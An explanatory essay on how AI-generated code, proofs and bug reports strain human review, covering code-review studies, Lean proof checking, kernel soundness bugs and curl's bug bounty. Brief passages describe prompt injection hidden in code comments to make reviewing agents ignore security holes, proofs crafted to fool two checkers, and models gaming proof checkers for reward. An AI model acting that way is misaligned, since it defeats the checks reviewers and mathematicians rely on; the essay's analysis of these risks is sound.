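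The firms in Chen and Stratton's study seem to have made more time for review by spending less on coding. The study's model implies that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. A team that used to spend 40 hours a week on coding and 20 on review would now spend about 31 and 29. Hiring outsiders would have helped less than this shift, because 82.8% of reviews went to somebody who had worked on the same code before. This reliance on familiar reviewers gives some support to the "missing junior loop" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, because if agents write most of the code, fewer people will get to know it well enough to review it.

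The November version also gives two scenarios for 2031. If people still do the reviewing, software output levels off at 57.8% above its pre-AI level, with 10.3% fewer engineers. If review becomes more productive at the same pace as coding, output rises by 341.4% and the number of engineers falls by 76.2%. Output per engineer would be about 1.8 times its pre-AI level in the first scenario and about 18.5 times in the second. The first scenario is close to what Catalini, Hui and Wu assume about checking, and the second is close to what Cunningham expects.

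The model's job losses also depend on demand for software growing more slowly than output per engineer. So far neither version has found a significant change in employment. For agents, the August version's estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, but they are consistent with a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers.

### Why unlimited code adds so little

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compares each developer who adopts an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because the earlier developer is less likely to have been using the same tools undetected. It also runs the same test on coding tools without AI, to check that the method doesn't produce an effect by itself.

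Interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer, increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines as before and 1.3 times as many releases. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since an agent may write 200 lines where a person would write 40. This makes the gap between growth in pull requests and growth in releases more informative than the much larger gap between growth in lines and growth in pull requests.

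The researchers explain the pattern with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. It would be zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and very high for two brands of petrol. If both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

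Y = [½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where Y is output, X is the amount of code and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. With twice as much code, output rises by 21%. With ten times as much it rises by just under 26%, and with unlimited code it rises by 26%, the cube root of 2. Amdahl's law sets a similar ceiling on time saved. Once code is unlimited, doubling human effort doubles output.

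The loss also grows with each stage. If unlimited code raises approved changes by 26%, and the next stage follows the same formula, releases rise by only 10%. The equal weights are only illustrative. AI also helps with later stages, which is one reason pull requests could rise by 65%.

The human work in H includes review, deciding what to build, preparing the release and launching the product, and the estimate doesn't separate these tasks. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

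The study also found that the number of new apps rose on the Apple App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but changed little on SourceForge, a software download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them. Faster code review would not help much in either case.

### One company that doubled its pull requests

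*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on commercial AI tools, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

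The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same months, they found that AI use at the April 2026 level was associated with about 1.5 times as many pull requests. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. It could reflect better models, AI tools missing from the company's usage records, or something unrelated to AI.

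Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to about $19 per pull request, after rising more than tenfold. An engineer earning $100 an hour costs that much in under 12 minutes, so a careful review could easily cost more than the tokens used to write the code.

Because more people were also writing code, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. The table's approximate figures come from applying the study's percentages to a starting total of 100 pull requests.

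| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the share of changes they commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of all changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The official target measured none of this, because a pull request that somebody approved with one click counted the same as one that two engineers had discussed for an hour.

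He and colleagues also compared changes that the company labelled as AI-written with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, the labelled changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review and received about 9% more human comments. They didn't go through more rounds of correction, which suggests that reviewers needed longer even though authors had no more to fix. But the labelled changes may have been more complicated.

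### Slower review or lighter review

At Chen and Stratton's firms, comments per pull request rose by 38.6%, whereas He et al. found that the share of changes with a human comment fell by almost half. Woodruff had written that most teams approve changes with little scrutiny. After reading the November version, Woodruff withdrew that claim and concluded that the typical firm was reviewing code more closely, a conclusion that is only partly convincing.

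Both results can be true of the same firm. Suppose 39 out of 100 changes get two comments each, and a year later 21 out of 100 get five each. The share of changes with any comment falls, but the average rises from 0.78 to 1.05 comments per change. Something similar happened at He and colleagues' company, where the average number of human comments per change also rose after June 2025. Reviewers seem to have concentrated on fewer changes.

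AI may also have written some of the extra comments at Chen and Stratton's firms. Yamashita reports that it wrote 23.3% of review comments there. If the 38.6% rise includes AI comments and there were none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 6%. Review labour grew by 43.4% and pull requests per person by 35.7%, so each pull request got about 6% more review labour, assuming a constant number of staff. These rough calculations suggest that the delay came mostly from waiting and only slightly from closer reading.

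A feature earns nothing while it waits for review, and its author has to remember how it works a week later. But an extra two days between submission and merging shouldn't count as two days' wages in the cost of verification, because most of that time may go to other work, even after a reviewer has opened the change.

Silent approvals are also ambiguous, because an engineer who spends 40 minutes on a change and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves it unread. Still, the rise in silent approvals does look suspicious at a company where each reviewer's load had doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before, as one would expect if reviewers had run out of time.

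Both papers also looked for errors that review had missed. At the company in He and colleagues' paper, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. It would probably have risen if lighter review had suddenly let through many serious and obvious faults. But engineers undo a change only if they notice the fault and removing the whole change is the easiest remedy. The measure therefore misses undiscovered security holes and code that works now but will be hard to extend later.

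The share of such reversals didn't rise, but their number per developer grew to about 1.4 times its earlier level as output rose. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level and new features to 2.1 times. He and colleagues can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project, which is mildly reassuring.

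Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Since developers were submitting over a third more changes, this probably means fewer reported bugs per change. But users can report only the bugs they run into, and the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers interviewed for the paper described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the employer required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

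### The case for replacing routine human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most code review. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. Human reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and what the code is for, and seldom catch deep logic errors. An agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests, then propose a fix and run it, at any hour.

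Review also spreads knowledge within a team. Monperrus thinks agents can do this too, by writing explanations and documentation for each change, but concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation, which pair programming and mentoring would have to replace. This argument doesn't fully account for the fact that most reviewers already know the code they review. Even with accurate explanations from agents, a team may have nobody able to judge the next change.

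Monperrus also thinks that having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. AI-written code tends to look plausible, so a reviewer who sees that the tests pass has little reason to spend an hour looking for a subtle mistake. If the reviewer does spend the hour, the queue grows. The company studied by He et al. had both problems. Many more changes were approved without comment, and reviews with comments never returned to their earlier speed.

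The proposed solution is an independent agent that reviews every change. People would step in when the agent is uncertain, when a change is risky or introduces a new architecture, or when the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

The evidence that agents can review code is weaker than the evidence that they can write it. Monperrus points out that they solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Solving a task means producing a change that passes the project's tests, whereas a reviewer has to find what is wrong with a change that already passes them. A benchmark for review would need changes with known faults, and would have to count both the faults an agent misses and the correct changes it rejects.

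Monperrus cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which AI review comments were often comparable to human ones. The studies probably understate what AI reviewers can do now, because they tested systems much weaker than today's agents. But comparable comments do not show that AI and human reviewers miss errors at a similar rate. If human comments are mostly about style, as Monperrus says, a machine could match them without catching any serious faults.

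Human review of AI-written code probably provides some real assurance. In the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper, a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, so someone was sending work back. Woodruff takes the small rise in finished work and the steady number of bug reports as a sign that reviewers were catching faults. Some of the extra code may have been unimportant, but the corrections were probably not all worthless.

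Monperrus accepts several objections. An agent may miss a fault and approve the change without expressing doubt, so several agents should have to agree. The reviewing agents may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, especially if they come from the same family. A hostile contributor could also hide an instruction in a comment or variable name, telling the agent to ignore a security hole. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this, which seems a good reason not to let agents approve code from strangers on their own.

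At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed most code changes and a third had no human review, yet the share of changes that were reversed did not rise. However, the company may have let only its safer changes skip human review. The result therefore supports replacing human reviewers for some routine work, but gives little guidance on payment systems or medical software.

### What makes review cheaper

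*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) proposes that a team's expertise and the structure of its review process determine whether AI makes its software better or worse. The theory is based on 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, sorted with the help of a language model. These sources record what practitioners believe, so they are more useful for finding ideas than for proving that those ideas work.

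The simplest idea is to make changes smaller. Woodruff recommends that authors generate less code, limit the size of each change and read it themselves before asking anyone else to. Faults are easier to spot in a 60-line change than in a 600-line one, and rejecting the smaller change wastes less work. At He and colleagues' company, the median change instead grew from 35 to 61 lines.

Splitting a large change into smaller ones forces the reviewer to recall the context each time. If a feature needs five changes that build on one another and each waits two days for review, the feature waits ten days. A team with a long review queue may therefore have to shorten it before smaller changes help much.

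Developers can do some of the checking before the code exists by writing the tests first. In the instalment example, a developer could write tests to check that the three payments add up to the full price, that a refund cancels the remaining payments, and that a declined card doesn't create an order. The agent then works on the code until it passes the tests. The reviewer can concentrate on whether the tests describe the right behaviour and on cases they leave out, such as a customer who changes currency halfway through.

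A test takes almost no effort to rerun, and it checks the agent's tenth attempt as thoroughly as its first. It also reduces monitoring work, because it can be run again when somebody changes the payment system next year. Tests work best if a person writes them or at least reads them closely, because an agent can make the same mistake about refunds in both the program and the test, and the test will then pass.

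Whether a person reviews a change can also depend on its risk. Suppose an agent has already checked a change, and a human review would cost $50 and catch half of the remaining faults. If 3% of such changes still contain a fault, then by the rule used for the consultancy's reports, the review is worth paying for when a missed fault would cost more than $50/(0.03 × 0.5), or about $3,300. A fault that charges customers twice will usually cost more than that, unlike one on a help page. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) similarly points out that a solo developer without users faces a different problem from a team with a ten-year-old application.

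Reviewing only a sample of low-risk changes can free many hours for riskier ones. A company that spends half an hour reviewing each of 1,000 changes a month needs 500 hours. If 600 of the changes are low-risk, people could review a random 30 of those in 15 hours and spend the other 485 hours on the 400 riskier changes. Each riskier change would get about 73 minutes instead of 30.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Otherwise, which changes skip review tends to depend on how full the queue is, and a tired reviewer may approve a change that needed attention without checking it closely. A change's author shouldn't be the only one to assess its risk, since a low rating means a shorter wait.

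A first review by AI is already common. In Chen and Stratton's November version, 79.1% of firms had a tool for it, yet pull requests took longer than before. The tools may have prevented even longer delays, but they had not removed the bottleneck. They save reviewers time only if reviewers can skip what the tools have checked. If reviewers still read everything, the tools help mainly by getting faults fixed before human review starts.

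AI review comments also have to be checked. At He and colleagues' company, review bots produced about half of all comments. If an agent leaves five comments on a change and two are wrong, somebody has to work out which two. Code authors who see too many false alarms may start to ignore correct warnings. The opposite mistake is automation bias, which here would mean approving a change because the agent found nothing.

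Woodruff warns that managers will struggle to tell better review from weaker review, because both shorten the time to approval. The random sample of low-risk changes can help. If 10% of these changes contain a fault, a reviewer who recognizes every fault has a 96% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30. If only 2% do, the chance falls to 45%, so a company would need several months of samples to notice a gradual decline.

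## Machine-written mathematics and proof checkers

A *proof checker* such as Lean can test every step of a proof written in a formal language. This lets mathematicians get much closer to certainty than a colleague reviewing a change to an online shop, who can never be quite sure that it has no faults. Until recently, writing proofs this way took so much work that few mathematicians did it. AI has greatly reduced that work, but it also produces new proofs faster than people can read them.

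### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 15 working years.

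OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker catches sign errors that a tired reader can easily miss, but none of the three manuscripts came with Lean code.

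About 45% of OpenAI's mathematics papers came with formal proofs in Lean, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog about Lean run by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, puts the share of results with formal proofs at only about a third. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean code "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside catalogue of the results closest to computer science. The catalogue marks the results that have Lean code, so readers can see which ones they would have to check entirely themselves.

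Not everyone was willing to do that work. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." When a paper includes a complete Lean proof, its producer has done most of the work of checking it, which otherwise falls to readers.

### How a proof checker works

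Suppose somebody wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the definition, the statement and the proof could look like this:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨j + k, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines an even number as one that equals twice some whole number k. The next two lines state the theorem that if a and b are even, so is a + b. In the last three lines, the proof sets j to half of a and k to half of b, then gives j + k as half of a + b. A built-in tool called omega does the arithmetic to show that a + b = 2 × (j + k).

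Lean expands these short instructions into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the *kernel* checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel applies the same test no matter who wrote the proof or how. A tool like omega, or an AI model, can be complicated and unreliable because the kernel still checks the proofs it produces.

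People still have to read the definition and the statement. If the author had forgotten the 2 and defined an even number as one that equals some k, every number would be even, and Lean would still accept the theorem with the same proof.

A mistake that makes a formal statement false is less dangerous than one that makes it too easy to prove, which can go unnoticed. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but allows zero, because Lean's natural numbers include it. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. A sound kernel would reject any attempted proof, so the mistake would tend to come to light.

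Readers must also check what a proof assumes. An author could add a false axiom, such as "every number is even", and prove the theorem from it in one line. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem, so the check takes seconds. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

### Faults in the checker

The kernel can be wrong too. Lean's developers fixed two faults in it within a week in July 2026. An attacker could exploit one of them only by running a hostile program alongside the kernel. Lean's release notes (2026) add that this fault did not affect "comparator", the tool they recommend for proofs that may be dishonest.

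The other fault was more serious because it could get past comparator as well. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it although it was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to its essentials and reported the fault, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

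Running a proof through a second, independently written checker gives some protection, and one such checker, nanoda, did not have Lean's fault. But Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit both that fault and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Lean's notes on the fix (2026) explain. Two checkers therefore protect well against accidents but less well against someone trying to fool both. An AI model rewarded for every accepted proof may behave more like an attacker than a careless mathematician. Still, after a fix, anyone can run old proofs through the corrected kernel, which is much easier than asking hundreds of referees to reread them.

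### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Xena recommends checking that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper before drawing any conclusion from the code. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that never states the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so the kernel has not checked the main result. OpenAI had not promised anything more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have concluded that the main result had been checked.

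The next checks are whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether an independent kernel accepts it. By mid-November nobody had systematically run these checks on the whole release, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

Comparing statements is quick when all the concepts are already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts check each definition, but takes much longer otherwise. In early November the start-up Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. At 100 lines an hour, a mathematician would need about 56 hours to read those definitions and more than 2,500 to read all the code.

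Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false. This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove, as with the theorem about even numbers without the 2.

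Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe a different problem in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, which is that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not match the written one.

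If the formal statement is faithful, the theorem is true whichever argument the Lean code uses. A mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written one, because nobody has checked that step. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no automatic translator can be perfect for all possible texts. A specialist can still read one page of Lean and decide whether it means the same as the paper.

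Formal proofs also need some upkeep. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on a small website that applied Xena's checks to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The owner can avoid the compilation failures by recording which version of Lean each proof needs. The exaggerated claims are harder to prevent, because kernels don't check the text around a proof.

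### What it costs to write a proof in Lean

Formal proofs took people years to write before AI could do it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, an Anthropic system wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. At the pace of the Kepler project, people would have needed about 520 work-years to write that much.

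That comparison overstates the AI's productivity, because the AI tends to write much more code than necessary. When the start-up Math Inc. formalized a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, pruning reduced the code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Anthropic also used many AI agents at once, so the number of days understates the computing involved. But Quanta Magazine reports that by November, Anthropic could do in 30 hours what had taken 11 days in September.

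Quality improved over the same months. In May, Meta published a formalization of 26 textbooks that turned out to be full of errors. In the autumn, outside experts were satisfied with the work of Anthropic and Axiom.

For an individual mathematician, the main burden is now learning enough Lean to check what the AI has written. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports taking a course in 2025 and probably being its worst student, yet learning enough in about ten hours of classes to check with confidence that research papers had the right formal statements. In early 2026 Taylor and a co-author had two of their papers in Lean within a month, and the work has become much easier since. This is one enthusiast's account, but Taylor knows of more than a dozen colleagues who have done the same.

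Some systems skip the translation. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool from Axiom that states a problem in Lean and looks for a proof there. Mathematicians write the explanation afterwards. The tool has solved some open research problems in about 24 hours.

Easier formalization also makes it possible to check older human-written proofs. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal proof settled whether it was correct only in November 2026.

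### Checks that anyone can repeat

Suppose 20 mathematicians want to rely on a 100-page paper and each needs 40 hours to check it. That takes 800 hours in total, and a twenty-first reader would have to check it from scratch. If the paper comes with a Lean proof, each of them might spend two hours checking the statement and let a computer check the proof, for a total of 40 hours. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this helps with a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result they use. Readers can also trust the proof without knowing whether the author is careful or even human.

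Running the checker sometimes costs money. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Renting a similar machine costs a few dollars an hour, which is very little compared with the wages of people who could read the proof.

This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that checking will stay expensive while production gets cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu could answer that the kernel's work counts as execution in their model, and that only reading the statement counts as verification. But even on that definition, verification now takes much less human work, because the work depends on the length of the statement and its definitions rather than the length of the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, even if its proof takes millions.

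The more people share a definition, the less checking each of them has to do. Mathlib also has over 100,000 definitions, and once experts have approved one, every later theorem can use it. AI-written libraries could lose this advantage if they grow faster than anyone can read them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that a rushed effort to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

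### Correct proofs that nobody understands

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve important open problems, but object that AI companies treat solved problems as the goal, while mathematicians treat them as a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for having reached it. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes their fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. The medallists also complain that companies announce solutions too hastily to draw out the new ideas or cite earlier work.

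A proof checker doesn't help with any of this. Lean accepts unreadable proofs as well as elegant ones, and it doesn't check whether the author has credited the right people. The medallists also worry about training, because students become researchers by solving problems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this problem the "missing junior loop".

The usual reply is that correctness and understanding are separate goods, and an easier way to establish correctness doesn't reduce understanding. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, is an example. He understood a proof he had worked on obsessively in 2019, but still had small doubts about it and challenged others to formalize it. A team led by Johan Commelin did so in Lean, and even simplified the proof, without fully understanding it. The formalization gave Scholze the certainty he had lacked.

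The reply is right about checking but doesn't fully answer the medallists, who object mainly to what the companies choose to produce. Scholze already understood the theorem before the team began. When a model solves a problem by itself, there may be nobody who already understands the result. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the forms of understanding to change, as they did when proofs first became too long for any one person to absorb. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI has produced. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences for this purpose. Kernels speed up checking but not interpretation, and each mathematician who wants to understand a proof still has to study it.

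### Verified software

The same method works for programs. In the earlier example of a shop that lets customers pay in three instalments, a proof can confirm that the payments add up to the full price, whatever that price is, whereas a test can confirm it only for the prices somebody thought to try.

Such proofs used to be too expensive for nearly all software. The team that in 2009 verified seL4, the small core of an operating system, had spent about 20 person-years on proofs for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Language models can now do much of this work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether models could write programs that provably met them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, and 27% in Lean. Progress in mathematics since then suggests that current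 models would do considerably better.

However, the benchmark supplies the specifications, whereas a shop has to write its own. "The three payments add up to the price" is not sufficient, because a program that charges nothing for two months and the full price in the third would satisfy it. The developer has to add that no two payments may differ by more than a cent, then work out what should happen after a refund, a declined card or a change of currency. Cunningham considered it hard to establish that code fulfils a specification. AI and proof checkers can make this easy, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes what the shop wants.

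Checking a specification of a shop's rules is harder than checking a theorem's statement. Mathematicians settled the definition of a prime number over centuries, and it is now stable. A shop's rules are partly unwritten and known only to its staff, and every new payment method or tax law can make the specification out of date.

A proof also covers only what it describes. A memory fault that became known in April 2026 was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs use when they run. The kernel was sound, but proofs about a Lean program assume that the runtime works.

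Suppose an AI agent writes 5,000 lines of code and proves that the code meets its specification. If the specification is 200 lines long, a reviewer who reads it instead of the code has 4% as much to read. If it is 3,000 lines of rules that nobody had written down before, the reviewer may save no time, since each rule can take longer to judge than a line of code. Verification should therefore be worthwhile first for components such as encryption and file compression, which have short, stable specifications and many users.

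## Bug reports, papers and court filings that others must check

Bug reports, research papers and legal briefs rarely come with anything as easy to check as a Lean proof. The people who receive them have to check the contents themselves, and they can't stop reading what strangers send because some of it is important.

The consultancy with the heat pump reports pays for both writing and checking, so it has a reason to stop generating drafts that cost more than they're worth. When a stranger sends in a document, the sender pays to produce it, but the recipient pays to check it. Suppose a bug report costs $1 to generate and has a 5% chance of earning a $1,000 reward. Sending it earns an average profit of $49, even if the recipient spends $300 checking it. Few people would spend two days writing a report for the same chance of a reward.

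### curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars and televisions contain it, and its maintainers put the number of installations at about thirty billion. From 2019 the project ran a *bug bounty*, which paid strangers for finding security vulnerabilities, with awards from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4%, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. An outside fund sponsored the awards, so the project's main expense was its own people's time.

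In 2025 security reports to curl became more frequent and much worse. By early July only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, and about a fifth were "AI slop", typically describing a nonexistent flaw generated by a language model. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could take up all of that time. Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025 records that twelve reports arrived in one week through HackerOne, the website that handled them, and that the team confirmed none.

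curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026, to remove the temptation to send in whatever a chatbot came up with. By April the slop had all but disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15–16%, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In late May the project was getting more than one a day, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). On one public holiday that month it received 18, which Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026 compares with two months' worth in 2024.

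The table shows a rough estimate of the work involved, based on three and a half people spending an hour each on every report, which is towards the lower end of Stenberg's range.

| | 2019 to October 2024 | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 15.4% | 5% | 15.5% |
| Hours of checking per month | 21 | 32 | 105 |
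| Hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability | 23 | 70 | 23 |

Low-quality AI-generated bug reports tripled the cost of finding each vulnerability. Better reports brought that cost back down, but there were so many of them that the total cost more than tripled.

Better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. Asked what curl had done differently, he replied under the name bagder that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had just stopped paying bounties, so the tools can't be the whole explanation, and it is hard to tell how much ending the bounty contributed.

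### The cost of true reports

A true report creates more work than a false one, which usually ends with a rejection. Somebody has to write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, draft a public advisory and agree on the details with the person who reported it. Security teams around the world then have to update their copies of curl.

Most of this work is repair, not verification. The flaws were already in the code, and attackers could have found them with the same tools. Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust* reports that by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, the same number the bounty had turned up between 2019 and July 2025. The repairs make users safer, but the same few people have to check the reports and fix the code, and they can't discourage true reports the way they could discourage slop.

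In July 2026 the curl maintainers stopped accepting reports for a month. They came back rested, and customers with paid support contracts got their usual service throughout. Stenberg had half expected worried companies to buy contracts, but none did. Stenberg (2026) then announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix a high-severity flaw, the first since 2023. Under unlikely conditions, a malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on a user's computer. A researcher at Anthropic had reported it on 15 September, six weeks after the pause ended. If the report had come on 1 July, it would have waited a month, so the pause carried a risk even though it seems to have done no harm.

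Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg accepts that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time, but he hopes more people will share the work.

A batch of reports in November showed how the work had changed. curl had enrolled in an Anthropic service that scans open-source software, and the first scan reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report suggested a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real faults in the code, although 40 were false alarms as security reports.

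Many of the flaws AI finds in curl involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. A *reproducer*, a short program that triggers the flaw, can prove the flaw exists, but the maintainers still have to judge whether it matters, and reporters may not accept their judgement. In one case a reporter appealed to MITRE, the organization that settles disputes over the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The maintainers had fixed the bug in December 2025, but between February and June 2026 they had to explain three times why it didn't belong in the catalogue before MITRE agreed.

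### Two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers publish papers before referees have seen them. Volunteer moderators check whether a paper is suitable, but they leave it to readers to find out whether it is right. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two more to reach 40,363, according to figures from Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

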